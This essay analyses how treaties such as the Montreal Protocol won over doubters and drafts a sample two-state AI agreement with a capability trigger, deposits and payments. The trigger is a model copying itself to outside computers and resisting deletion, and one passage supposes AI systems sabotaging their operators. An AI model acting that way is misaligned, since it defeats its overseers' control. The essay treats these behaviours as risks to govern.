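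Norway and Sweden wanted a treaty that would freeze emissions and then cut them. In November 1979 they settled for the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which more than thirty governments signed in Geneva. Its members promise to "endeavour to limit and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent air pollution". The convention sets no reduction targets or deadlines and, according to a footnote, contains no rule on liability for damage. It is more definite about research, exchange of information and a shared network of measuring stations.

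The doubters could sign because the text required almost nothing of them. The Scandinavians got regular measurements of whose sulphur was landing where, and a forum where they could keep arguing their case. The Soviet Union signed for a reason unconnected with acid rain, which was that a treaty with the West on an uncontroversial subject served its policy of détente. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had called for European conferences on the environment in 1975.

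The 1979 treaty was an early *framework convention*. Scholefield and colleagues describe a framework convention as a broad treaty that starts with loosely specified duties, which its members later make specific in *protocols*. A protocol is a separate agreement that members of the convention need not join.

In 1985, 21 countries signed the first sulphur protocol in Helsinki, promising to cut their emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. West Germany signed, having changed its position in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. The Soviet Union could sign because the protocol let a country reduce either its total emissions or only the sulphur that crossed its borders. Britain and the United States did not sign, but Britain accepted a limit in 1994 under a protocol that gave each country its own target.

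### The Vienna Convention of 1985

The ozone negotiations also began while the threat was disputed. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the earth from the sun's ultraviolet light. In 1985 France, Germany and Britain, which had large CFC industries, were "not convinced there was a problem", according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows.

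They could still join the Vienna Convention, which governments adopted that March. The Centre for International Law's *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985) shows that members must cooperate in research, monitor the ozone layer and report what they have done. They must also control activities "should it be found" that these damage the ozone layer or are likely to.

That is a very weak if-then obligation. The convention does not specify a test, a body to make the finding or the size of the resulting cuts. A government that rejected the evidence could say that nobody had yet made that finding. The convention does give members a procedure for adopting protocols, on six months' notice.

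### The Montreal Protocol of 1987

News of the ozone hole over Antarctica broke as governments were signing the convention. British scientists had found that early-spring ozone there was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. American and Japanese satellites had missed the loss because their computers rejected readings far below what the models predicted.

The discovery of the ozone hole didn't settle the argument. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005), Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, recalls that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that didn't fit the models and might have had natural causes. He also says that thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in the industrial countries live. The models predicted no worldwide loss for at least twenty years at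 existing emissions.

Governments signed anyway in September 1987, and this time they agreed on numerical limits. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990) required industrial countries to hold their consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels from the middle of 1989, then cut it by 20% from July 1993 and by 50% from July 1998. The last cut would take effect unless two-thirds of the members, together accounting for two-thirds of consumption, voted to cancel it, so the default favoured the governments that feared the danger.

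The members also agreed to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They could change the size and timing of the cuts by a two-thirds vote if the majority represented at least half of consumption. Such an *adjustment* bound every member six months after notification, including those that had voted against it. Adding a new chemical required an amendment, which under the Vienna Convention binds only the states that accept it.

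A party that doubted the threat but signed anyway was accepting cuts that had not yet been set. It had some protection, because a group of parties with more than a third of the votes or more than half of the consumption could block any adjustment.

### Why the opponents of controls signed in Montreal

Benedick calls the European Community, then twelve countries, the main opponent of controls. He writes that it based its position largely on data from a few chemical companies, and that his team once came across an official European instruction drafted on the letterhead of the French producer Atochem.

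Much of the bargaining concerned trade rather than the danger. Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the protocol's control measures for the United States, described the bargaining in an oral history for ADST, an American association that records diplomats' memories. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so they could have met a production limit by exporting less, leaving importing countries short. The Americans wanted to limit consumption, meaning production plus imports minus exports.

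Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission worked out that the protocol could limit both. Neither was authorized to propose this, so a Swedish delegate did. Europe agreed fairly easily. The US Environmental Protection Agency objected, and Reinstein overrode it during the final week in Montreal.

Other governments got terms that met their own concerns. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep using halons, related chemicals that put out fires in military aircraft, and the protocol only froze these, starting in 1992. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could delay every limit by ten years. They also had a reason to join, because members agreed to ban imports of the chemicals from non-members and to list products containing them for a similar ban. Reinstein says this was a signal to countries such as South Korea, whose manufacturers might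 otherwise have undercut refrigerators made with costlier substitutes.

American companies accepted the idea of international controls in September 1986. Benedick credits their pragmatism and the growing scientific consensus. Reinstein points out that some of them, notably DuPont, were already working on substitutes, while the British company ICI didn't have any yet. Both explanations may be true. Both men negotiated for the United States, so their accounts of European motives come from the opposing side in the negotiations.

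One group that doubted the threat paid for research into it. In 1985 the British government, which opposed strong controls, stopped funding the scientists who had found the ozone hole, and an association of American chemical manufacturers replaced the money. The manufacturers also opposed controls, but Benedick says they wanted an answer either way so that they could plan. An optimist about AI might pay for a good test of danger for the same reason, since an early answer is valuable to anyone about to make a large investment.

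### How the ozone limits came to bind

In March 1988, six months after the signing, an international scientific assessment established that CFCs and halons caused the ozone hole. It also found that ozone had declined over the populated northern hemisphere. Members then tightened the protocol repeatedly. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. The United Nations' *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone* records that they used the adjustment procedure at their second and fourth meetings. UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* lists five rounds of adjustments or amendments between 1990 and 1999. The number of controlled chemicals eventually grew from 8 to more than 90.

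The timing of the Montreal Protocol affects what it proves. The protocol entered into force in January 1989, and its first limit applied from that July, more than a year after the assessment. The doubters had promised to make cuts later, and no member had to meet a limit while the cause of the ozone hole was still in doubt.

Signing the treaty changed companies' behaviour even before the assessment. In January 1988, two months earlier, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington. Benedick argues that the treaty made research into substitutes profitable because companies now knew that the CFC market would shrink.

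### Weather weapons: a ban on something few expected to work

Between 1967 and 1972 the US Air Force seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail, North Vietnam's supply route to the South, to make more rain and turn the roads to mud. Pentagon officials later called the results limited and impossible to verify. Some scientists and politicians feared that future weapons might steer storms, trigger earthquakes or alter the climate, but few military planners expected to have such weapons soon.

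In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), and states began signing it in May 1977. Its members may not attack each other by manipulating natural processes if the effects would be "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded that "widespread" meant an area of several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" meant months, or about a season. The convention has no end date. A member that suspects a violation can ask for a committee of experts to establish the facts, or complain to the UN Security Council.

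The United States had already stopped military cloud seeding, and its Senate had asked for such a treaty in 1973. The Soviet Union could present the ban as progress on disarmament. Mexico and some other states objected that the threshold seemed to permit smaller-scale environmental warfare, but exempting minor techniques made the ban easier for the two superpowers to accept. Peaceful uses also remained legal, so governments could still try to make rain for their farmers.

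Nearly eighty states have joined the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), and none is known to have used its complaints procedure. This is little evidence that the treaty restrained anyone, because if the weapons it bans don't work, states would have complied without it.

### Arctic fishing: a ban before the industry exists

Ice used to cover the central Arctic Ocean all year, so nobody could fish there. As the ice retreated, governments had to consider a possible fishery without knowing whether there were enough fish to catch or what catching them would do to the ecosystem.

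Talks on a fisheries agreement for the central Arctic Ocean ended in November 2017 after two years, according to IISD (2017), an institute that reports on environmental negotiations. The five Arctic coastal states, four other states and the European Union signed the agreement in October 2018, as Vylegzhanin, Young and Berkman note in *The Central Arctic Ocean Fisheries Agreement*. The signatories included China, Russia and the United States. Canada's fisheries minister called it the first agreement of its size reached before any commercial fishing began in an area of the high seas, according to Sevunts in *Arctic nations and fishing powers sign ‘historic’ agreement on fishery*.

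According to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's text of the *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, the parties could agree partly because they believed commercial fishing there was "unlikely to become viable" in the near future. They promised not to let their ships fish commercially in the area until an international body, or the parties themselves, had adopted rules for managing the stocks. Meanwhile, they run a joint research programme and meet at least every two years to consider whether the fish could support a fishery.

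The coastal states presumably wanted to keep foreign fleets from depleting fish stocks that also swim in their own waters. Distant fishing powers such as China, Japan and South Korea gained access to shared data and an equal say over when fishing starts. Parties could accept research before fishing whether they expected to find plentiful fish or none.

For the first sixteen years, the parties can open the fishery under their own interim rules only by consensus, so any party can veto the opening. After that, the agreement continues in five-year extensions, but any party can block the next extension by objecting. These rules protect each party from both uncontrolled fishing early on and a permanent ban. A party can also withdraw at any time on six months' notice.

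The agreement entered into force for Canada on 25 June 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Agreement to Prevent Unregulated High Seas Fisheries in the Central Arctic Ocean* (2018). It could start only once all ten signatories had ratified it, so its first term runs until June 2037 for all of them. The agreement will be harder to keep if researchers find valuable fish before then.

### Whether states sign only what changes little

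The doubters could sign all four treaties because they gave up little at the time. Likewise, if the safety measure in the numerical example cost a hundredth as much, even a sceptic who put the danger at 0.12% would accept it.

| | When states signed | What they had to do first | When the first firm limit applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution | 1979 | Research, reporting, monitoring | 1993, under a later protocol |
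| Ozone layer | 1985 | Research, reporting, monitoring | 1989, under a later protocol |
| Weather weapons | 1977 | Refrain from a form of attack few expected to work | 1978 |
| Arctic fishing | 2018 | Refrain from fishing where nobody fished | 2021 |

An objector can say that these treaties therefore prove very little. States signed them because they would have behaved in much the same way without them, and a treaty that costs a doubter nothing is no evidence that doubters will make sacrifices. The acid rain case supports this well. Britain accepted the convention when it contained no number and rejected the protocol that did. Even the protocol may have asked little of many of its members, who together had cut their sulphur emissions by more than half by 1993. Britain's emissions also fell by roughly a third over the same period, although it had promised nothing. (States do sometimes accept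 large sacrifices at once, as the naval powers did in Washington in 1922, but nobody there doubted that battleships were dangerous.)

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that undemanding early duties can lead within a few years to limits that change whole industries. Its 1987 targets were beyond the technology then available, according to Benedick, and its members later phased out the chemicals altogether. They could also tighten limits without signing a new treaty each time. New treaties would have let reluctant governments stay out, as Britain did over sulphur.

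But the reply answers only part of the objection. The members tightened the limits after they agreed about the danger, and while substitutes were turning out cheaper than expected. Montreal shows that a treaty signed during a dispute can let states act quickly once evidence settles it, but not that a government will bear a heavy cost while it still thinks the danger is imaginary. If the March 1988 assessment had found a natural cause, the Europeans would have had good reason to seek the votes to cancel the 50% cut.

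The method also depends on what the first treaty contains. Under the air pollution convention, governments that wanted limits had to negotiate a new protocol, which any doubter could decline to join. The Montreal Protocol already included the cuts, and doubters needed a large majority to stop the last one. Villalobos and Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, suggest that a framework convention on AI list its future protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them. This would help keep the talks moving, but doubters could still refuse to agree. A scheduled limit that applies unless the parties cancel it puts more pressure on them.

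### Why AI is a harder case

Something like the first stage of these treaties already exists for AI. The dialogue and incident line between the United States and China resemble the research and reporting duties in the 1979 and 1985 treaties. The Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention, which Scholefield and colleagues call the first legally binding international treaty on AI, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

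The next step would require giving up far more than it did for CFCs. CFCs were worth billions of dollars, but manufacturers could replace them and still make refrigerators. A company or government that gives up a more capable AI model has no substitute for it. Its rivals might also gain a military advantage, which no country expected from CFC products.

The Arctic agreement and ENMOD suggest that negotiators should ban practices before anyone depends on them. For AI, they might ban giving a model sole control of nuclear weapons, or training runs far larger than any that companies plan. The opportunity may be brief. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year, a limit set at a hundred times the compute of today's largest run would start to constrain companies in less than three years. The Arctic agreement took more than three and a half years to enter into force after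 talks ended.

Slow procedures are a more general problem. More than four years passed between the signing of the Vienna Convention and the first limit on CFCs. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubled every four months, it would grow about 7,000-fold in that time. Finke contrasts this kind of growth with ozone depletion, which he calls slow and roughly linear. But according to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had more than tripled from its natural level without any visible effect on ozone, which then collapsed once the concentration passed two parts per billion. The ozone layer is now slowly recovering, so the delay was survivable, but a later protocol could not reverse a permanent loss of control over AI.

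Montreal's voting rules are also hard to transfer to an agreement between two leading powers. When only two states vote, a two-thirds majority requires both, so either can block any adjustment. Adding members would let the others outvote one of the leaders, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. If votes were weighted by computing power, as Montreal weighted them by consumption, a country with more than half of the world's total would have a veto and its rival would not.

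Two governments could restrain most of the leading AI companies, whereas the Montreal Protocol needed trade restrictions to keep manufacturers in dozens of countries from profiting by staying out. With so few parties, they could also write later limits into the original agreement, to take effect on set dates unless both agreed to cancel them. The government less worried about the risk would then have to weigh all the limits before signing, and could no longer count on blocking each increase.

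## A sample agreement between two states, with numbers

A trigger, a deposit and a payment are hard to judge separately, because each changes how much is needed from the others. The short draft agreement below combines them, for illustration only. State A, the optimist, puts the danger at 2%, and state B, the pessimist, puts it at 40%. As in the earlier example, each state loses 100 units in a catastrophe, and preventing it requires both states to halt, at a loss of 10 units each.

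### The draft

1. *Testing.* Each state reports every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP before it starts and opens the model to testing. This threshold falls to a third of its level each year unless both states agree otherwise.
2. *Trigger.* A appoints one testing body, B appoints another, and those two choose a third. The trigger fires when two of the three confirm that a model can copy itself to outside computers and resist deletion.
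3. *Halt.* Seven days later, both states stop every training run larger than the one that produced the model. The halt lasts three years, even if the agreement ends sooner, and the size limit falls to a third each year. Only the two states together can cancel it. A state that disputes the trigger obeys the halt while it argues.
4. *Deposit.* On signing, each state leaves 12 units with a third party and keeps the interest. A state that refuses a halt or leaves early loses its deposit to a fund for safety research.
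5. *Payment.* B leaves a further 3 units with the third party. A receives them after five years if the trigger has not fired. Otherwise B gets them back.
6. *Term.* The agreement lasts five years, with a review every year. If the states can't agree at a yearly review, the existing terms continue. After five years the agreement lapses unless both renew it.

### Why the clauses take this form

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide policy that would prevent training runs above a critical compute threshold. State A would see that as an unconditional promise and refuse it. In this draft, compute only determines which models the bodies test, so State A can keep training larger models until one shows the named capability.

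Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed something similar to clause 2 for companies. They would agree on common capability limits and not cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. Fauchet asks who would measure and enforce such limits, and expects any standard to need revisiting within a year or two.

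The panel of three is meant to keep either state from controlling the trigger. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a technical body can order a pause when a model shows worrying capabilities, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions, so a state that thinks the risk is low could block every pause. The seven days before the halt leave time for that treaty's dispute procedure, which gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it.

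The panel can also be more accurate than its members. If the three bodies make mistakes independently, the panel will catch 80% of dangers and raise false alarms in 5% of safe worlds, as in the example, even if each body catches only about 71% of dangers and raises false alarms in 13.5% of safe worlds.

Three years may be too short for a halt. Scher and colleagues think a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The calculations below assume that three years is enough to remove the danger. The halt has to outlast the agreement, because otherwise a halt triggered by a warning in the final month would protect B for only a month.

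The threshold in clause 1 falls automatically to offset better training methods. If efficiency triples each year, a company in the fifth year can use about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP to match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in the first year. Under a fixed threshold, nobody would test that model.

### What each state expects

The conditional promise alone is worth 0.95 units to A and 28.5 to B. A puts the chance that no trigger fires at 93.5%, and B puts it at 65%. With the payment, they expect:

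A: 0.95 + 0.935 × 3 = about +3.8

B: 28.5 − 0.65 × 3 = about +26.6

Nearly three-quarters of A's gain comes from the payment. The deposits don't affect the calculations, since each state expects to get its deposit back. The calculations leave out the cost of testing, so A would refuse if testing cost it more than 3.8 units. They also count the payment even if a catastrophe comes without warning, when money may be worthless. Leaving it out in that case would lower A's figure by about 0.01 and raise B's by about 0.2.

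### What happens in each outcome

| Outcome | Chance on A's forecast | Chance on B's forecast | A's result | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No danger, no warning | 93.1% | 57% | +3 | −3 |
| False alarm | 4.9% | 3% | −10 | −10 |
| True warning, both obey | 1.6% | 32% | −10 | −10 |
| True warning, A disputes it, deposit of 12 | Included above | Included above | −10 | −10 |
| True warning, A disputes it, deposit of 8 | Not in the sums | Not in the sums | −108 | −100 to −110 |
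| Danger without warning | 0.4% | 8% | −97 | −103 |

In the first outcome, A has accepted five years of testing, taken the money and never halted anything. B has paid 3 units for protection it turned out not to need. A will probably say it was right all along, and B may ask for a lower payment if they renew.

In a false alarm, each state loses 10 units without any benefit, and A also misses the payment it expected. Neither state can tell a false alarm from a true warning that both obeyed, because either way they halt and no catastrophe follows. A may therefore believe it lost 10 units because of B's fears, even if the halt saved it 100.

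Suppose the danger is real and two bodies confirm it, but A's government decides that they have misread the result and puts the danger at zero. With a deposit of 12, A would lose 12 units by refusing and 10 by obeying, so it obeys while disputing the result. If the deposit were only 8, A would expect to save 2 units by refusing. It would then lose its deposit, and both states would suffer the catastrophe. B may also have spent up to 10 units on a halt that did nothing without A.

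With a deposit of 8, A refuses to obey only if it puts the danger below 2% after the warning, because it also counts the chance that it is wrong. If A ignored the warning and kept its original estimate of 2%, it would be indifferent between obeying and refusing. If it believed the warning and raised its estimate to 25%, it would obey without any deposit.

The deposit of 12 might not be enough. If A thinks it has more than one chance in six of getting the money back by disputing the trigger, a refusal costs it less than 10 units on average. The halt might also cost more than 12 units by the time the trigger fires. Scher and colleagues suggest placing important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew from the agreement. Data centres would probably gain value as AI did, so they would keep up with the cost of a halt better than money would.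 But few governments would want a foreign state to hold their data centres.

In the last outcome, the agreement fails. B puts the chance of this at 8%, so even by B's forecast the agreement removes only four-fifths of the danger.

The bodies could miss a danger because they never test the model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites might miss data centres that use less than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. At 40% of their top speed, that many chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about a month. The paper also finds that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

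As the threshold in clause 1 falls, a secret training run needs fewer chips to exceed it. By the fifth year, about 120 H100s could exceed it in a month, and a site of that size is very hard to find. A lower threshold therefore covers models trained more efficiently but is easier to evade.

A model that has already passed its tests can also pose a danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects substantial danger from the further training and use of existing models and calls limits on large training runs an "imprecise approach". The draft would miss this danger unless the bodies retested models after release.

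The states may also be unable to carry out the halt by the time the trigger fires. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines whether governments would still be able to restrain AI if they came to see the risk as unacceptable. Its plan requires governments to monitor chips, track chip production, and watch even small clusters that could run a catastrophically dangerous model. The sample draft requires none of this, which is a serious gap. Scher and colleagues would have each state submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days.

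### Changing one assumption at a time

| Change | A expects | B expects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3.8 | +26.6 | Both sign |
| False alarms in 30% of safe worlds | +0.6 | +25.5 | Both sign |
| False alarms in 40% of safe worlds | −0.7 | +25.1 | A refuses |
| Test misses 60% of dangers instead of 20% | +3.1 | +11.7 | Both sign |
| Deposit of 8 instead of 12 | +3.8 | +26.6 | Both sign, but A may refuse the halt |
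| A thinks the test gives a warning 40% of the time, danger or not | −1.4 | +26.6 | A refuses |

False alarms break the deal first, since A won't sign if it expects them in more than about 34% of safe worlds. The example's 5% false-alarm rate covers the whole five-year term. If each tested model had its own independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one across ten models would be about 40%, and A would refuse even if the tests caught every danger. To test ten models and keep the total at 5%, the panel would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.5% per model. A lower compute threshold would mean more models to test, so the panel would have to be more accurate.

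Both states would still sign if the test missed more dangers, though the agreement would protect B less. B would refuse only once the test missed about 91% of dangers. If the test misses 60%, B puts the chance of a catastrophe without warning at 24% instead of 8%. A still expects most of its gain because B is paying it, so A has little reason to ask for a better test.

The smaller deposit doesn't change what the states expect to gain or lose by signing, if A intends to obey. If B knew that A would refuse every halt, and B halted alone, B would expect to lose about 5.5 units by signing.

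Whether A signs depends less on whether it trusts the test than on how often it expects a warning. Suppose A thinks warnings are uninformative. If it expects one only 5% of the time, it still signs, because the payment is worth more to it than avoiding an occasional pointless halt, and it obeys the warnings because of the deposit. If it expects a warning more than 27% of the time, it refuses to sign, even if the test is excellent.

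A might become suspicious if the testing bodies take sides. If A's body never confirms a danger and B's always does, the third body decides alone. With that body's error rates, A's estimate after a warning would be 9.7%, just under its break-even probability of 10%. Both states would still sign, but A would obey only because of its deposit.

The deposit and the payment increase the pressure on that third body. If A thinks a warning is false, it would save 10 units and earn 3 by persuading the body not to confirm it. If there is no warning, B still puts the danger at 12%, so it would gain about 5 units from a confirmation, including the payment it would no longer owe. Clause 4 penalises a state for refusing a halt but not for influencing the testers.

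### A checklist for judging a draft

1. How many models will inspectors test during the term, and what is the total chance of a false alarm? With ten tests at 5% each, A refused to sign.
2. Who decides if each state's own testers vote as their government wants? In the sample, the third body decided alone, and its warnings no longer persuaded A to obey.
3. Does either state profit if the trigger fires, or if it doesn't? The payment gave both states an extra reason to put pressure on the testers.
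4. Would a state that rejects the warning still lose more by refusing than by obeying? Use the cost of the halt on the day the trigger fires, and allow for the chance that the state gets its deposit back. A deposit of 8 failed, and a deposit of 12 would fail if the halt came to cost 13.
5. Which dangerous models would nobody test? The sample missed models trained at hidden sites and models that became dangerous after they had passed.
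6. Can both states still carry out the halt when the trigger fires? Without a chip register, they may not know which computers to stop.
7. What happens to each number if every review ends in deadlock? A fixed compute threshold would have let equally capable models escape testing, and a halt that ended with the agreement might have lasted a month.
8. How much would each state gain without the payment? A would gain only 0.95 units, so a slightly worse test or a small testing bill could make it refuse.
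9. How likely does the more worried state think it is that the danger will come without warning? In the sample B puts this at 8%, and no deposit or payment in the draft lowers it.

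## Judging how much of the obstacle a design removes

State A signs the sample agreement expecting the trigger will probably never fire, and state B signs because it fears the trigger will fire. At least one of their forecasts is badly wrong. A legislature asked to ratify the agreement, or a third country asked to hold the deposits, could reasonably wonder whether two signatures given for opposite reasons are evidence of a good deal.

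### When people agree for opposite reasons

The *Pareto principle*, a standard assumption in economics, holds that society should prefer one option to another if everyone affected does. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) objects that people can prefer the same option for different reasons, which he calls *spurious unanimity*. He imagines a poor country that is offered a free bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect foreign goods and techniques to end a way of life they consider backward. The others value that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to add a little convenience and change nothing else. Mongin concludes that their unanimity gives an outside funder no reason to build. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning.

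The conditional promise in the numerical example fits Mongin's description. If a warning comes, the optimist will think the odds are three to one that it is false, and the pessimist will think they are more than ten to one that it is true. So their signatures alone don't show that the promise is worth making. In Mongin's view they don't count against it either, because conflicting reasons leave an observer uncommitted.

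People can also agree for the same reason and be wrong together. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each secretly draw a ball from an urn that contains very few white ones. Anyone who draws a white ball assumes that the other person didn't, so if both draw white, both report that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both reports can infer that it is even. Two governments could make a similar mistake if each had concealed one case of an AI system sabotaging its operators and dismissed it as a freak event. Both would rate the danger as low, and only someone who knew about both cases would see a pattern.

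### Telling a safeguard from a bet

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a test that separates useful deals from mere bets. Each party must prefer the deal under its own forecast, and there must be some single forecast under which all of them would gain. Two people who bet on the price of oil fail this test, because under any shared forecast one side's expected gain is the other's expected loss. An inventor who gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and an investor who gives it 30% can pass. She can't bear the risk of losing her own money and he can, so both would still want the deal if he shared her forecast.

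The conditional promise passes easily. If the probability of danger is *q*, each party prevents an expected loss of 80*q*. It expects to pay 8*q* for acting on true warnings and 0.5 × (1 − *q*) for acting on false ones:

expected gain = 80*q* − 8*q* − 0.5 × (1 − *q*) = 72.5*q* − 0.5

Both parties therefore gain at any shared estimate of the danger above about 0.7%. An observer whose own estimate is above that level has a reason to support the promise, whichever party is right.

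*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) sets a stricter standard. It describes a bet between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson about whether a pillow had a natural filling. Each was 90% sure of winning $100 from the other, but they had to cut the pillow open to find out, and the winner had to replace it for $50. Each expected to make $35, even though together they were certain to lose $50. By the paper's criterion, one outcome is better than another only if total welfare is higher under every reasonable belief, meaning every mixture of the parties' own beliefs. In the numerical example, the reasonable beliefs are all the estimates from 2% to 40%.

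*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) requires each party to gain under every party's forecast. The table applies all three tests to four deals and assumes that a unit is worth the same to both parties. In the bet, the optimist pays 10 units if a warning appears, the pessimist pays 2 if none does, and they split a judging fee of 1 unit.

| Deal | Shared estimates at which both gain | Total gain at 2% and at 40% | Both gain on both forecasts |
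|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional promise | Above 0.7% | +1.9 and +57 | Yes |
| Sample agreement, with its payment of 3 | Above 4.5% | +1.9 and +57 | No |
| Unconditional promise for a payment of 9 | Above 19% | −16 and +60 | No |
| Bet on the warning | None | −1 and −1 | No |

Both parties would accept the bet, since the optimist expects to gain 0.7 units and the pessimist 1.7. But the bet protects nobody, and the judging fee is wasted just as the pillow was. The same objection applies to any outcome-dependent payment that stands alone. The no-trade theorems give careful parties a reason to refuse such a bet, and the welfare tests give an observer a reason to disapprove even if the parties accept.

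The paid unconditional promise is harder to judge. It resembles a variant of the pillow story in which Bob thinks the pillow is poisonous. Brunnermeier and colleagues' test can't rank that bet, because destroying the pillow does good if Bob is right and harm if Joe is. Similarly, paying for immediate restraint wastes 16 units if the optimist's estimate is right and saves 60 if the pessimist's is. To support it, an observer has to take a side on how dangerous AI is, at least by putting the risk above 10%. By this standard, if-then obligations avoid the dispute about risk, while payments for unconditional restraint only get the optimist to stop arguing about it.

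Gilboa and colleagues' test can be applied without knowing what the parties really believe. They imagine a regulator who asks two financial firms to name a single forecast on which neither would lose. A legislature could ask its treaty negotiators the same question, and a government could not distort the answer by exaggerating its optimism to get a larger payment.

But the test accepts any shared forecast, however strange. Gilboa and colleagues concede that a bet could pass if somebody added a possible future in which the bet brought everyone "eternal bliss". Negotiators would therefore have to agree first on a list of possible outcomes, which is difficult when some people expect AI to cure every disease. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, also suggest that the test may be too narrow for people who can't settle on a single probability, as many governments probably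 can't for AI.

### Experiments with an uncertain danger line

Nobody knows how capable AI must be to become catastrophic. A trigger at least gives the parties a threshold they can see, and laboratory experiments on climate cooperation suggest why that might help.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) had 400 students in Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten chips at 10 cents and ten more at €1, and every chip earned each member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, every member lost a further sum, usually €15. When the group needed 150 chips, an equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. The players announced non-binding pledges before buying. Ten groups played each version of the game.

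| Chips needed | Loss per player | Average pledged per group | Average bought per group | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no damage. When the players didn't know how many chips they needed, they pledged slightly more than when they knew, but bought about half as many.

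Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the width of the uncertain range in an experiment with 500 students. Theory predicts a sharp dividing line. Suppose everyone else has bought an equal share of the highest number of chips the group might need, and one player is considering a last €1 chip. The chip earns that player 5 cents, so it costs 95 cents net. If the range is 10 chips wide, the last chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50. If the range is 20 chips wide, it cuts the chance by 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents, so a selfish player keeps the money. The dividing line is at a width of 15.8 chips, where the benefit equals the cost.

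The students behaved much as predicted. When the number was certain to be 150, eight groups in ten avoided the loss. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups bought enough to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. No group escaped with a range of 140 to 160 or 135 to 165. With a range of 100 to 200, one group gave itself a 7% chance. (The results for the known number and the widest range match those of 2012, so the two papers may report some of the same groups.)

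An agreed trigger can be as exact as a target of 150 chips, but the students respected that target because missing it would cost each of them €15. A country that crosses a negotiated line loses nothing unless the agreement imposes a penalty, so a forfeited deposit or a trade restriction has to replace the €15 loss. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar lesson for the climate and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol as an example.

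The experiments don't show that disagreement about the damage from AI is harmless. All the students knew that they would lose at least €10 if their group failed, and a player who contributed nothing while the others did their share would have saved only €5.25. Somebody who saw a 2% chance of losing €15 would expect to lose only 30 cents, so they would have no selfish reason to contribute. The students also accepted the same odds, whereas governments don't know the odds for AI. Studies differ on whether unknown odds make cooperation worse, according to a short review in *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

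A trigger normally fires after the parties have spent some time in uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 people playing in groups of six over ten rounds. Most groups knew only that the amount they needed to raise to prevent catastrophe was between $0 and $240. In the sixth round, some groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed this range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased contributions and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A less precise warning, with a range of $84 to $156, didn't help. An AI warning that means only "the danger is getting closer" may therefore achieve little, so the agreement should attach a specific duty to the warning.

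### Why negotiators miss contingent deals or delay them

Negotiators don't always notice that a contingent deal is available. *It's a Bet!* (Kray, Lind and Thompson, 2005) reports two experiments, one with a live negotiation and one with a written scenario, which varied the relationship between the negotiators and the pressure on them to account for their decisions. When these two concerns were out of balance, people were less likely to explore their differences as a shared problem and build an agreement around them. American and Chinese diplomats answer to demanding governments and have little trust in each other, so they may be badly placed to find such a deal. Technical experts from both sides could draft options privately before the formal talks, although the experiments didn't test this.

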